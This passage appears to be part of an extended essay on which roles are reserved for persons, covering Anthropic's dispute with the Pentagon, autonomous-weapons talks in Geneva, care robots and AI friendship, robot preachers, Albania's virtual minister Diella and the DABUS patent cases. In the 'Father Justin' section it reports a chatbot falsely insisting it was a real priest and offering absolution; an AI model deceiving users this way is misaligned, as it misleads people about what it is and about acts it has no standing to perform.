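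Amodei's objections depend on the limits of current systems. If engineers built a reliable system with proper guardrails, his objections would no longer apply to it, but Leo's still would. Amodei comes closest to an argument of principle when he mentions critical judgment, but he is writing about what an unsupervised system can be trusted to do, and he does not claim that only a person could do it. He refuses mass surveillance for different reasons. He calls it incompatible with democratic values, and more reliable surveillance would presumably be worse. A later company statement, quoted by TechCentral.ie (2026), again puts the unreliability of current models first.

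Even a contingent objection started a serious dispute. Emil Michael, the undersecretary of war, called Amodei a liar with a "God complex" who wanted to control the military himself. The department then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which restricted its military business. In the summer, a federal judge in California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company, as TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* reported. But on 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation made under a different rule. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges as saying that the question turned "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The court cared only that the department could not count on the software, though Anthropic's reason matters to a philosopher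 because it determines whether the company should ever change its mind.

### The talks in Geneva

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, although the ordinary law of war applies to them. Governments have discussed one for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states and five protocols covering weapons such as mines, incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts agreed on what rules might contain but did not settle whether they should be binding. In October, 163 states backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations.

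The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November for a review held only every five years. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, asked them for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. Early on 21 November, the members instead gave the experts two years to develop an "instrument", which could be binding or non-binding, and to recommend which it should be. According to Yeni Şafak's *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı*, Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, told reporters that the text might combine binding and non-binding parts.

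LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian report drawing on the *Guardian*, says that Russia dragged out UN talks to prevent stricter limits on autonomous weapons and that the United States did not support binding rules. More than 100 states wanted a treaty. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the result of the talks a "significant achievement", though the Secretary-General had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. According to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

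The Red Cross wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can predict and those that directly target people, and to restrict all others. The ban on unpredictable weapons is based on reliability, and even Simpson and Müller, who sum up their position as "Regulate; don't ban", could support it. Heyns and Leo would ask for the ban on targeting people. A government indifferent to arguments about dignity might still vote for that ban, because a sensor can recognise a tank much more easily than it can distinguish a fighter from a farmer with a rifle, or a man who is surrendering from one who is reaching for a grenade. That government might want to reconsider the ban once sensors improved.

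The experts have until 2028. Decisions under the convention require consensus, so any member that dislikes their text can block it.

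## The carer and the friend

A well-made machine that lifts a frail woman out of bed puts her in no danger, and she may prefer it to a careless nurse. But critics say that robots built to look after old people, and chatbots sold as friends, do not care about anyone. This is a milder form of one objection to killing by machine, that nothing in the machine recognises the human being in front of it.

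### Caring for someone and caring about her

The word "care" can mean tasks such as lifting someone, feeding her and reminding her to take her tablets. It can also mean an attitude, that of wanting things to go well for her for her own sake. In *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) call the attitude "caring about" someone and distinguish it from caring behaviour. A nurse washes and feeds her patients because it is her job, and she would probably stop if the hospital stopped paying her. She may also come to care about some of them, but she washes and feeds the others too.

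The practical tasks of care are hard to reserve for persons. Anyone who wanted to reserve lifting would have to name a property of persons that lifting requires, and hoists already lift people. A feeding machine might choke a patient or fail to notice that she has lost her appetite, but these objections depend on how well the machine works. Some people would even choose a machine for the most intimate tasks. For example, a man who is ashamed to have his daughter wash him may mind a machine less.

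Caring about someone is a stronger candidate, because a machine that wants nothing cannot want a person to be well, however gently it handles them. But this reserves a role for persons only if the role requires caring about someone. The nurse's example suggests that paid care requires it only in part, if at all. Someone who turned out not to care about you would not be your friend, so the claim that caring about someone is part of the role itself is more plausible for friends than for carers.

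In practice, the people who do these tasks often provide company too. Robert and Linda Sparrow worried in *In the Hands of Machines?* (2006) that robots would take away some of the little human contact that old people in care still have. A cleaner may be the only person a housebound man talks to all week, and he would lose that conversation if a robot did the cleaning. A care home could meet this objection by spending the hours it saves on visits, but it might cut those hours to save money instead.

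### The deception argument

Sparrow and Sparrow's main objection is to robots that seem affectionate. It runs roughly like this:

1. A robot feels nothing, so it cannot care about anyone.
2. An old person who takes comfort in a robot's affection usually does so because she believes that the affection is real.
3. Her belief is false.
4. It is wrong to comfort someone by encouraging her to believe falsely that she is loved, even for her own good.
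5. So we ought not to give her a robot's show of concern in place of care.

They think people want to be loved and cared for, not just to believe they are. Coggins (2025), in *Friends are not “electric” (characters)*, says they hold that anyone who humours the old person takes part in a lie.

The second premise is true of some people and some robots. Paro, a furry robot seal that many care homes have tried, moves and makes noises when someone strokes it. A woman with a clear head can enjoy this while knowing that it runs on a battery. The philosopher Elder (2016) recommends designs that are unlikely to fool anyone, and thinks Paro is a good example because we rarely meet seals. A realistic robot baby could more easily confuse a patient. Hornsby likewise separates users who are deluded about having a robot friend from those who are playing an imaginative game. Nobody has lied to the second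 group. But someone with dementia may move between the groups, knowing one day that the seal is a toy and worrying the next that it is hungry.

The fourth premise is too strict if it allows no exceptions. When a confused man asks where his wife is, some nurses say she will be along later, though she died six years ago. Many families would forgive this. The premise is more convincing when the deception is a permanent arrangement, particularly if the people who chose it benefit, as when a son gives his mother an affectionate robot so that he can visit less often.

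Earp and colleagues describe a related dilemma for companies that sell AI companions. If the company keeps reminding the user that her AI friend does not care about her, she may feel disappointed. If it lets her forget, she may tell the system things that she would otherwise tell only someone who cared about her. A company that earns more when people talk longer has a reason to let her forget. The deception argument is therefore a good reason to restrict how companies design and sell these products, but it does not apply to someone who knows what she is talking to and likes it anyway.

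### Friendship and mutual goodwill

Critics of machine friendship usually start from Aristotle, who distinguished friendships based on usefulness, on pleasure and on good character, and thought the last kind was the best. He also held that friends must wish each other well and both know it. He remarks that you can love wine, but it would be absurd to wish it well, except by hoping that it keeps so that you can drink it.

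In *With Friends Like These*, Lott and Hasselberger (2025) describe friendship in much the same way. Each friend cares about the other for the other's sake, both know and welcome this, and they do things together. To show what the first condition excludes, they imagine a heartless vet who treats animals very well but only for money, and would just as happily kill them if that paid better. If you found out that a friend had always regarded you this way, you would stop thinking of her as a friend, however many presents she had given you.

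The argument against machine friends is that friendship requires goodwill on both sides and a chatbot has none. This is a constitutive claim, about what friendship is, so making the chatbot better at conversation does not answer it.

### Danaher's behavioural standard

The Irish philosopher John Danaher accepts the demanding, Aristotelian idea of friendship and denies that it excludes robots. Danaher (2019), in *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship*, argues that we can reasonably regard robots as virtue friends, which is the usual name for friends of the highest kind. In an earlier essay on the subject, which IEET, a technology think tank, published on its website, he lists four conditions that philosophers often set for such a friendship:

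1. The friends share values and interests.
2. They are honest and present themselves as they really are.
3. They regard each other as equals.
4. They spend time together in many different circumstances.

A robot that can only play chess fails the fourth condition, but Danaher expects engineers to solve that problem. The first two are harder, because they seem to require an inner life. His answer is that we never see anyone's inner life:

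1. All we ever have to go on, in judging whether a human friend shares our values and cares about us, is how the friend behaves.
2. We are nevertheless right to regard some people as true friends on this evidence.
3. If a robot behaved in the same way, and as consistently, we would have the same evidence about the robot.
4. So it would be reasonable to regard the robot as a true friend too.

He did not think the robots of the time behaved well enough, so his claim was about what behaviour would suffice. He also rejects the charge of deception, asking how a robot's behaviour is misleading if everything it does confirms that it cares about you. It might one day act in its manufacturer's interest and against yours, but human friends also betray people.

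Danaher has a second argument for readers who do not accept the first. Most human friendships fall short of Aristotle's ideal and are still worth having. Your regular tennis partner could be lying about his job and his family, and you could still enjoy playing with him. Friendships based on pleasure or usefulness can also be one-sided, Danaher argues, so a robot without feelings could take part in one. He describes Boomer, a bomb disposal robot "killed" in Iraq, whose comrades gave it a military funeral with a 21-gun salute because they felt it had saved their lives.

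He then considers the worry that such friendships would make people shallower with each other, or leave some old people with nothing but robots. He thinks nobody will force old people into this, and that robots might help. A daughter who has to lift and wash her mother every day can find it hard to treat her as an equal. If a machine did the lifting, the two might be better friends.

### What the behaviour is evidence of

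The philosopher Sven Nyholm answers that we care about what our friends think and feel, as well as what they do. Utrecht University's *Can humans be friends with a robot?* reports his view that robots, which have no emotions, cannot create this kind of intimacy even if they imitate friendly behaviour. Danaher is right that behaviour is our evidence, but that does not mean behaviour is what we want. Someone who buys a Vermeer may have only a certificate as evidence that it is genuine, but if it is a fake, she has lost something even if she never finds out.

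Elder makes a similar point with the film *The Truman Show*, in which a man's wife and best friend are actors in a television programme about him. He gets the same outward behaviour as someone with real friends, yet few people would choose his life. Danaher could reply that the actors do not behave consistently, since they talk about Truman differently when he is out of the room. That is a good reply, but it requires us to count behaviour the user does not see. A companion chatbot says equally loving things to many other people, and its manner can change overnight when the company updates it. In 2023 the makers of Replika, an AI companion, stopped it from responding to sexual advances, and some users were distressed that their partner had turned cold. Today's companions therefore fail Danaher's test if we count all of this, but Truman's friends pass it if we count only what the user sees.

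The third step of Danaher's argument is also doubtful. When your friend laughs, you infer that she is amused, partly because you laugh when you are amused and she is a similar kind of creature. A chatbot learned from human writing, and its makers often trained it further to sound warm. It would therefore produce affectionate sentences whether or not it felt any affection, so those sentences are weaker evidence of affection than a friend's would be. Evidence about how the system works might one day make up for this weakness, but Danaher's argument was supposed to make such evidence unnecessary.

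Coggins argues against the idea that being a friend means performing well, which some of Danaher's allies take from the sociologist Erving Goffman. Goffman compared waiters and receptionists, who must look pleased to see you whatever they feel, to actors. Coggins points out that people often make friends by dropping the act. A gay man who passes as straight at work but tells one colleague the truth is treating that colleague as a friend. A robot has nothing to confide because it has never experienced anything, so her condition for friendship also depends on an inner life. A robot could report that its wheel had jammed, but it could confide this only if the jam had been an ordeal for it.

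Danaher's second argument is stronger, though critics dispute the word "friendship". The Lamarr Institute's *My friend, the robot* argues that even a friendship based only on usefulness has to be reciprocal. Two shopkeepers who send each other customers both benefit, while a robot gains nothing from anyone. Ryland (2021), in *It's Friendship, Jim, but Not as We Know It*, treats friendship as a matter of degree and argues that people can already have some degree of it with social robots. She still requires mutual goodwill, and according to Lott and Hasselberger, she attributes it to robots on the grounds that they are designed to interact with people and not to harm them. But the same is true of objects that have no goodwill, such as high chairs. It seems better to say that people can enjoy and benefit from these machines without being their friends. Valerie Tiberius takes a similar position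 in the University of Minnesota's *Has Being Human Fallen Out of Style?* She holds that chatbots cannot be ideal friends because they do not care about us, but that a friendship can be good for something without being ideal.

### Wishing a chatbot well

Most of this debate is about whether a machine can be a friend to you. Lott and Hasselberger ask whether you can be a friend to the machine, and conclude that you cannot:

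1. To be a friend to someone, you must care about their good for their own sake.
2. This makes sense only if they have a good of their own, one that does not depend on anybody else's purposes.
3. What is good for a tool depends entirely on what people want it for.
4. An AI companion is a tool.
5. So you cannot sensibly be a friend to an AI companion.

They compare a camel with a car. Both have parts that work together, and both can be in good or bad condition. But we can't say what good condition is for a car without mentioning what drivers want from it, whereas a camel's heart and lungs serve the camel even if nobody rides it. A collector may love a car for its lines or history and refuse to drive it. He still doesn't want its spark plugs clean for the car's own sake, and if he said he did, we would wonder whether he thought the car was alive.

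Chatbots seem different because they talk about what they want. Lott and Hasselberger therefore imagine Lamentbot, which plays a person in despair so that trainee therapists can practise on it. A virus that made it repeat the word "fourteen" would be bad for the software. But what is good for the software may conflict with what is good for the character it portrays. If a trainee cheered Lamentbot up permanently, the character would be better off but the software would be broken. A user who comforts a "sad" companion is concerned for the character, much as a reader may be concerned for Anna Karenina. The concern can be sincere, but there is nobody whose life it could improve.

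The argument depends on the fourth premise, and Lott and Hasselberger are writing about present systems. If a future system could suffer, its suffering would presumably be bad for it whatever its makers had built it for, just as a guard dog's pain is bad for the dog. But having a good of one's own is not enough for friendship, since mosquitoes and ferns have one by Lott and Hasselberger's test.

They do identify a loss that the others overlook. A widower may miss having someone to cook for as much as having someone cook for him. A machine companion that listened perfectly would still give him nobody to look after, though it might ask him to care for it.

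### What each relationship is for

Earp and colleagues ask what relationships do for people and which of those functions a machine can perform, setting aside whether an AI system can be a friend in the full sense. In their model, there are four functions, and each kind of relationship has its own mix of them, with some considered out of place. We expect a parent to provide care and exercise authority. Close friends are supposed to care for each other without keeping track of who owes what. A boss may give orders and pay wages but may not flirt.

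| Function | Between people | With an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Each meets the other's needs without expecting repayment | It can meet many needs patiently at any hour, but it has no concern for the user and no well-being that she could promote |
| Transaction | Each gives and gets a fair return | It needs no return itself, so the real exchange is with the company |
| Hierarchy | One has legitimate authority over the other | It may have the knowledge to lead, but it is doubtful that it can take responsibility for its orders |
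| Mating | Finding and keeping a sexual partner, perhaps to have children | It can simulate desire and attachment but cannot feel them or have children |

The model explains why the same reply can be right from one chatbot and wrong from another. Suppose a user says he is lonely, and the chatbot answers that it cannot discuss his personal life. This is a sensible limit for a maths tutor but a serious failure for a chatbot in a mental health service. In an American sample, the researchers found that people's expectations about these functions predicted their moral judgments better than the closeness or kinship of the people involved.

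A company sets the terms for an AI companion, much as parents do for a nanny. The parents pay her, and she looks after the child without charging the child for each hug. But the parents love the child and would try to make the loss easier if they had to let the nanny go, and the nanny might be sad to leave. A company that shuts down an unprofitable companion has no such attachment to its users. Some people avoid this problem by running open models on their own computers.

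Earp and colleagues' model describes what people expect, and they do not claim that these expectations are morally right, so the model cannot prove that any role belongs to persons. It is more useful for dividing a role into its parts. A machine can take over much of what a nurse does, because patients already accept that they or someone else will pay for it. It can also take over some of what a friend does, such as listening at three in the morning. It cannot take over a friend's concern for the other person's own sake, which nobody can buy from a human being either.

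### Stein and the children

Adults can usually remember what they are talking to, but a small child may not have learned the difference yet. Stein (2024), in *The Personhood Conferral Problem*, imagines a lifelike robot that acts as nanny and tutor, that the family treats as one of its members, and that the children prefer to any person. Most writers on AI risk fear that engineers will fail to give machines the right goals. Stein fears that they will succeed in making machines that people accept as persons. His argument has roughly these steps:

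1. To say something is to take responsibility for it. A shopkeeper who hangs up a "closed" sign and goes on selling has to explain himself, and if he does it often enough the sign stops meaning anything.
2. A machine cannot take responsibility. A calculator that shows 4 has not committed itself to anything.
3. So it is a mistake to give a machine the status of a speaker, let alone that of a guardian.
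4. Children become persons by growing up among people who hold them responsible and whom they hold responsible in return.
5. So children raised mainly by machines might never fully become persons.

Stein supports the second step by saying that a machine's outputs are merely the effects of causes. This is weak, since the shopkeeper's brain also works by causes. His better reason is that a chatbot does not correct itself out of a desire to be loved or a fear of losing its place in a group. A child who lies to her brother finds out that he is hurt, and that she cares that he is. A robot nanny could say "That wasn't fair", and the child might learn the rule, but she would not have hurt anyone.

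The last step is more speculative. Stein writes of a "speciation event", after which people could no longer recognise their ancestors as members of the same species. He offers no study of children who have spent years with such machines, and a child who uses an AI tutor for an hour after school is not being raised by one. Children also talk to teddy bears without losing the ability to talk to people, but teddy bears don't answer, and Earp and colleagues cite evidence that children are readier than adults to regard robots as real social partners. *Children-Robot Friendship, Moral Agency, and Aristotelian Virtue Development*, a more moderate 2022 article from Bucharest, accepts that robots cannot be virtue friends but argues that they can still help children to exercise virtues.

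Stein wants an age limit of 18 for AI that closely imitates people, and wants its makers to prove that it is safe. But his argument is mostly about how children learn to speak and to answer for what they say, and a seventeen-year-old has been doing both for years. It supports a rule against using machines as the main carers of small children much better than it supports a limit of 18 in particular.

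### The same words under another label

If people value care for what lies behind it, the same message should mean less to them when they believe a machine sent it. Rubin and colleagues tested this in *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human Versus AI-Generated Empathy* (2025), a series of experiments with several thousand participants, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Participants described an emotional experience and received a sympathetic reply written by an AI, but the researchers told some of them that a human had written it. Those participants found the replies more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. The difference came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care. Participants also thought less of a reply when they suspected that the supposed human had used AI to help write it.

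Since the replies did not differ in quality, the experiments show that people respond to who they think is speaking, but not that they are right to. Similarly, wine tastes better to many drinkers when they think it was expensive, although the price does not change the wine. If the label stopped making a difference in twenty years because everybody had grown up with chatbots, that would not show that the chatbots had begun to care. The label effect therefore reflects a belief about machines and a preference that goes with it, and the claim that friendship is reserved for persons must rest on the separate argument about goodwill.

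The preference still matters, as it did for the patient who discovered that her therapist had felt only boredom. The participants who read the "human" label were in the position she was in before she found out. They felt better because they believed that someone had sympathised with them, but no one had. Sparrow and Sparrow could cite this to support their second premise.

But people can still get some comfort from a companion they know is a machine. De Freitas and colleagues found in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025) that people felt less lonely after talking to an AI companion, by about as much as after talking to another person and by more than after watching videos. Feeling heard seemed to explain much of the benefit. They measured effects only over a single conversation or about a week of daily use, so the results do not show whether someone who relies on a companion for years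 ends up with more friends or fewer.

Fang and colleagues ran a longer trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), in which nearly a thousand people used a chatbot for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation, but participants chose how much to use the chatbot. Those who used it most were lonelier at the end, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But lonely people may talk to chatbots more, and the trial had no comparison group without a chatbot.

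Elder distinguishes loneliness, which is a feeling, from isolation, which is a lack of other people. A chatbot's company may relieve loneliness, as a radio does for some people, but it cannot end isolation. The chatbot might still do that by encouraging its user to see other people. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) lists better relationships with other people among the possible benefits of companions, but warns that companies have brought them into wide use with little systematic study of the harms. A shy man who practises on a chatbot and then rings his neighbour is less isolated than before. If he finds the chatbot so agreeable that he never rings her, he may feel less lonely but be more isolated, and researchers who ask only how lonely he feels will count him as a success.

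## The priest, the government minister and the inventor

A bishop has to ordain a priest and a head of state has to appoint a minister, whereas nobody has to appoint a friend. Some of the acts priests and ministers perform, such as absolving a sinner or signing a contract for the state, take effect only if whoever performs them has standing. A parishioner who knows the words of absolution by heart still cannot absolve his neighbour, so how well a machine could perform these acts seems irrelevant.

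### How saying something can do it

The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin explained acts of this kind in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962). When a registrar declares a couple married, she is not describing a marriage that already exists, because her words bring it about. Austin called such utterances performative, and set out conditions for them to work, roughly as follows:

1. There is an accepted procedure with a conventional effect.
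2. The people and the circumstances are right for that procedure.
3. Everyone involved carries it out correctly and completely.
4. If the procedure is meant for people with certain thoughts or intentions, they have them, and later act accordingly.

If any of the first three conditions fails, the act misfires and has no effect. Austin imagines someone who smashes the bottle against a new ship and announces a name of his own. The ship does not get that name, because nobody had chosen him to name it. If only the fourth condition fails, the act is insincere but still takes effect, so a man who promises to pay without intending to has still made a promise.

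A machine's lack of feeling is therefore less of an obstacle here than in friendship. A registrar who dislikes a couple can still marry them, whereas someone who feels no goodwill towards you is not your friend. The main obstacle is the second condition, and whoever controls the procedure decides who meets it, so a shipping company could let a computer name its ships.

The company would probably say, though, that it had named the ship by computer. Traffic lights already work like this. A driver who ignores a red light commits an offence, although no official decided at that moment that he should stop. The light has legal force because a public authority with power over the road put it there. A machine can therefore carry out an act that requires standing when a person or public body holds that standing. Anyone who objects to machines in these roles should explain why that arrangement is wrong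 or unavailable.

### Father Justin

In April 2024, Catholic Answers, an American organisation that explains and defends Catholic teaching, put an animated chatbot called Father Justin on its website. The character had a grey beard and a priest's collar. The technology site Futurism reported that, when users asked, it insisted it was a real priest and lived in Assisi. Users also found that it would hear a confession and offer absolution, and it once approved of baptising a baby in Gatorade, a sports drink.

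Catholic Answers responded within days by dropping the character's priestly title and collar and bringing him back as Justin, a lay theologian. In its statement, the organisation joked that it could not say he had been laicised, the Church's term for losing the status of a priest, because he had never been a priest.

The 1983 Code of Canon Law, the Catholic Church's main body of law, leaves no room for a machine confessor:

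1. Only a priest can give sacramental absolution (canon 965).
2. Only a baptised man can validly receive ordination (canon 1024).
3. Only a human being can receive baptism (canon 864).
4. So a machine cannot become a priest, and any absolution it pronounces is void.

None of these canons mentions the confessor's wisdom or kindness. In the fourth and fifth centuries, the Church rejected the view of the Donatists, North African Christians who held that unworthy clergy could not give valid sacraments. A priest's absolution is therefore valid even if he is bored or unworthy.

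The Church waives some of its requirements in emergencies. A priest normally needs official permission to hear confessions, but any priest may absolve someone in danger of death. Ordination is still required. Baptism in an emergency does not require ordination, and anybody with the right intention may perform it, including someone who is not a Christian. If a hospital robot poured water over a dying baby and played a recording of the right words, its lack of ordination would not matter. The baptism would presumably still fail because the robot intended nothing, and intention has more to do with being a person than ordination does.

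The advice about Gatorade was an ordinary mistake that better training could correct, since baptism requires water. But no training could have made the absolution valid. A user who believed it was real might not have gone to a priest, which in Catholic belief is a serious loss. By removing the title, Catholic Answers let the software keep answering questions about doctrine, which requires no ordination, without implying that it could do more.

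### Robots in the pulpit

Preaching depends less on standing than absolution does. A sermon by someone without permission to preach may break a church's rules, but the congregation can still learn from it. Before the current AI systems arrived in places of worship, the psychologist Joshua Conrad Jackson and his colleagues had studied how people respond to robots that preach. They reported three studies in *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment* (2023):

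- At Kodaiji, a Buddhist temple in Kyoto, a robot called Mindar delivers a fixed sermon. The researchers surveyed 398 visitors who had heard either Mindar or a human priest.
- At a Taoist temple in Singapore, they randomly assigned 239 people to hear a sermon from a human priest or from Pepper, a small humanoid robot.
- Online, 274 American Christians read a sermon. The researchers told half of them that a human preacher had written it and the other half that an AI program had.

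In both temples, people found the robot less credible than the human priest, and those who heard the robot showed less religious commitment, measured partly by donations. The online readers also found the sermon less credible when they believed an AI had written it, apparently in part because they thought the AI had less of a mind.

The Kyoto visitors were not randomly assigned, so those who heard Mindar may already have differed from the others. Mindar also repeats a script, and Pepper was built to greet customers in shops, so the temple results may not apply to a preacher that can answer worshippers' questions. The online study avoids this problem because it varied only the supposed author.

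Jackson and colleagues explain their findings with the theory that people trust religious leaders who visibly make sacrifices for their beliefs, for example by fasting or giving up marriage. If the theory is right, lack of credibility is a greater obstacle to robot preachers than any rule about ordination, because a church can change its rules but a robot would still have nothing to give up. But people also learn from printed sermons whose authors they know nothing about, so a robot that nobody would follow might still teach them something.

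### Albania's virtual minister

On 11 September 2025, the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a new cabinet that included a computer-generated woman named Diella. She was to oversee all public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services, according to bne IntelliNews' *Albania names world's first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet* (2025). Albania has long struggled with corruption in procurement, and Rama promised that tenders would become "100% incorruptible".

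Diella, whose name means "sun", began as an assistant on e-Albania, the Albanian government's website for public services. According to *Albania makes history with AI cabinet member* (2025), a summary by the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, Albania created the system with Microsoft and launched it in January 2025 to help people navigate the site and obtain official documents.

President Bajram Begaj's decree of 12 September appointed only Rama. Its second article, which AI World gives in English, made him responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. Euronews Albania's *How Will the Appointment of the 'Virtual Minister' Be Carried Out?* reports that the president's office described this as a specific function assigned to the prime minister. When journalists asked Begaj whether the arrangement violated the constitution, he avoided calling Diella's role a ministerial post, according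 to CP24's *Albania's leader appoints AI-generated minister to tackle corruption* (2025).

Three days later, Begaj appointed 16 ministers. Diella was not among them, but the list in Euronews Albania's *President Begaj Decrees 16 Ministers of the Rama 4 Government* includes a human minister of state for public administration and anti-corruption.

Albania's constitution reserves the role of minister for human beings, though it doesn't use the words "natural person". Article 103 lets anyone who has the capacity to be a member of parliament become a minister, and Article 45 gives the right to be elected to citizens aged 18 or over. No software is a citizen, so Diella does not qualify. Reports disagree about which part of the constitution applies. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) cites Article 100 for the rule that ministers must be natural persons, but that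 article deals with how the cabinet works.

The avatar addressed parliament by video on 18 September. Semini (2025) reports in *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament* that the avatar argued that the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood" and asked members to judge it by its function, not its origin. This is the argument from competence, and it fails here on legal grounds because the constitution's eligibility rules mention citizens. Even if Diella could run a tender better than anyone in Albania, it would have what Moor calls the ability to decide, but not the power.

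Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly* reports that Rama told members the decree had made Diella one of his own responsibilities, and that he let the video of its speech run in his own speaking time. Under parliament's procedure, the speech therefore counted as Rama's. Opposition members banged on their desks and walked out.

### Who did the minister's work

There is no public evidence that Diella has decided anything. In October 2025, DW found no evidence that the system had played a real part in any decision. Besmir Semanaj, an information technology expert, called it "just a chatbot", and the government had not explained what data it used or who supervised it. That month, Rama announced that Diella was "pregnant" with 83 digital children, meaning AI assistants for his party's members of parliament. In February 2026, according to Shehu (2026) in *World's first virtual minister in court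 in Albania*, Semanaj still saw no public evidence that the system was making decisions autonomously. The same month, a summit in Dubai gave the project an award for innovation in government.

Several people therefore did the supposed minister's work. Rama held the responsibility and used his own time for the speech, and human officials presumably went on awarding the contracts. The face and voice were those of Anila Bisha, an Albanian actor with a career of almost 40 years. In December 2024 she had signed a contract that, according to her court filing, let the government use her image and voice for the e-Albania assistant for one year. She was at home watching the presentation of the cabinet when she saw her likeness presented as a minister.

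Bisha is suing the cabinet and Rama, as well as the company that helped produce the avatar and AKSHI, the state agency that runs e-Albania. She wants one million euros in damages and has asked the court to suspend the use of her likeness until it rules. The government says it did nothing wrong and her claim has no basis. People address her in the street as "Minister Diella", and she told Shehu that she had worried about what the avatar would say in parliament. The face, the voice and probably the software stayed the same when the avatar became a minister. Her complaint depends on its change of role, from telling people where to find a form to speaking for the state.

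In December 2025, a special anti-corruption court ordered house arrest and other measures against senior officials of AKSHI. Special prosecutors suspect Mirlinda Karçanaj, the agency's former director, and her deputy of helping to rig tenders for favoured companies, according to Albeu's *Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears at SPAK over tender case*. They also say that two other men intimidated rival bidders into withdrawing their appeals. These are allegations, and Karçanaj has asked for a process that does not presume her guilt. The High Court has since replaced her house arrest with a duty to report to the authorities, according to Java News' *Nuk pres të më besojë njeri". Karçanaj thyen heshtjen*.

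The investigation weakens Rama's best argument for a machine minister, that a machine cannot take a bribe, although it does not concern anything Diella did. The people who choose a program's criteria for scoring bids may have relatives in the construction business. If they wrote a requirement that only one company could meet, the program would apply it to every bidder. A machine could still make corruption harder, for instance by keeping a tamper-proof record of every score, but it would not need to be a minister to do that.

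### The Constitutional Court's answer

In October 2025, 39 members of the opposition Democratic Party called Diella unconstitutional and challenged the presidential decrees in Albania's Constitutional Court. The court rejected their request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. It did not decide whether the arrangement as a whole was constitutional. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) gives two reasons: the disputed lines concern one office-holder, Rama, and lay down no general rule that the court may review in such a case, and the members had no right to bring a dispute about powers that were not theirs.

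The judges described Diella as an AI platform without legal personality, an instrument for processing data in public tenders. According to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), they concluded that the rules on who is eligible to be a minister do not apply to it. They meant that nobody had appointed Diella as a minister, so there was no appointment to check.

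Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. As *Zbardhet vendimi për "Diellën"* (2026) reports, they held that a minister must be a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility for decisions. They also held that presenting Diella as a minister conflicts with the law on how the government is organised, so it was not just a matter of image.

In Austin's terms, the majority thought that nobody had carried out the procedure for making a minister, whatever Rama had said publicly. That seems to describe the decrees correctly. But the dissenters were right that a title can do harm even if it has no legal force. A builder who loses a contract and has heard that Diella decides tenders may not know whom to complain about. Catholic Answers ended a similar confusion by withdrawing the title it had used, but the Albanian court's ruling left Rama free to keep calling Diella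 a minister.

The court added principles for future cases. A technological tool cannot create, extend or transfer public powers, and responsibility for what officials do through AI stays with the official or body that the law gave the power to. It must be possible to suspend a system if someone may have tampered with its data. An Albanian ministry could follow these principles and still let software do nearly all the work on a tender, as long as a human official had the power to award the contract and was responsible for the result.

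### DABUS and the title of inventor

Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, applied for patents on a food container and a flashing emergency light, but said he had invented neither. He named DABUS, an AI system he had built, as the inventor, and claimed the patents for himself as its owner. He and his lawyers filed the same applications in many countries to test whether an inventor has to be a person.

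The UK Supreme Court gave its answer in *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents* in December 2023. The judges took it as given that DABUS had produced the inventions by itself, so the machine's competence was not in dispute. Lord Kitchin, writing for a unanimous court, reasoned along these lines:

1. Under the Patents Act 1977, the inventor is the person who actually devised the invention, and this means a natural person.
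2. DABUS is not a person of any kind, so Thaler's applications named no inventor.
3. Someone else can get the patent only through a right recognised by law, such as an employer's right to what an employee invents.
4. Owning DABUS gave Thaler no such right. The owner of a cow owns her calf, but that rule covers physical things and does not extend to ideas.
5. So the Patent Office was entitled to treat the applications as withdrawn.

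Lord Kitchin stressed that the court was interpreting an existing statute. He did not try to answer the policy question of whether the law ought to grant patents for inventions that machines make. He said the outcome might well have been different if Thaler had claimed that he was the inventor and that he had used DABUS as a sophisticated tool.

Lord Justice Birss had dissented in the Court of Appeal. He agreed that a machine could not be an inventor in law. But the statute required Thaler to say whom he believed to be the inventor, and Birss thought Thaler had complied by honestly stating his belief that the invention had no human inventor.

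Other countries have treated Thaler's applications slightly differently. South Africa granted him a patent in 2021 with DABUS as the inventor, although its patent office does not examine applications in depth. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 2024 that only a human being can be an inventor, but allowed Thaler to name himself as the inventor and add that he had caused DABUS to generate the invention.

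American law also requires a human inventor. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a federal appeals court held that the word "individual" in the Patent Act means a human being, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. In November 2025, the US Patent and Trademark Office replaced its 2024 guidance with new guidance that treats AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment. A natural person must have conceived the invention, which means that she formed in her mind a definite and permanent idea of the complete invention as it would work in practice.

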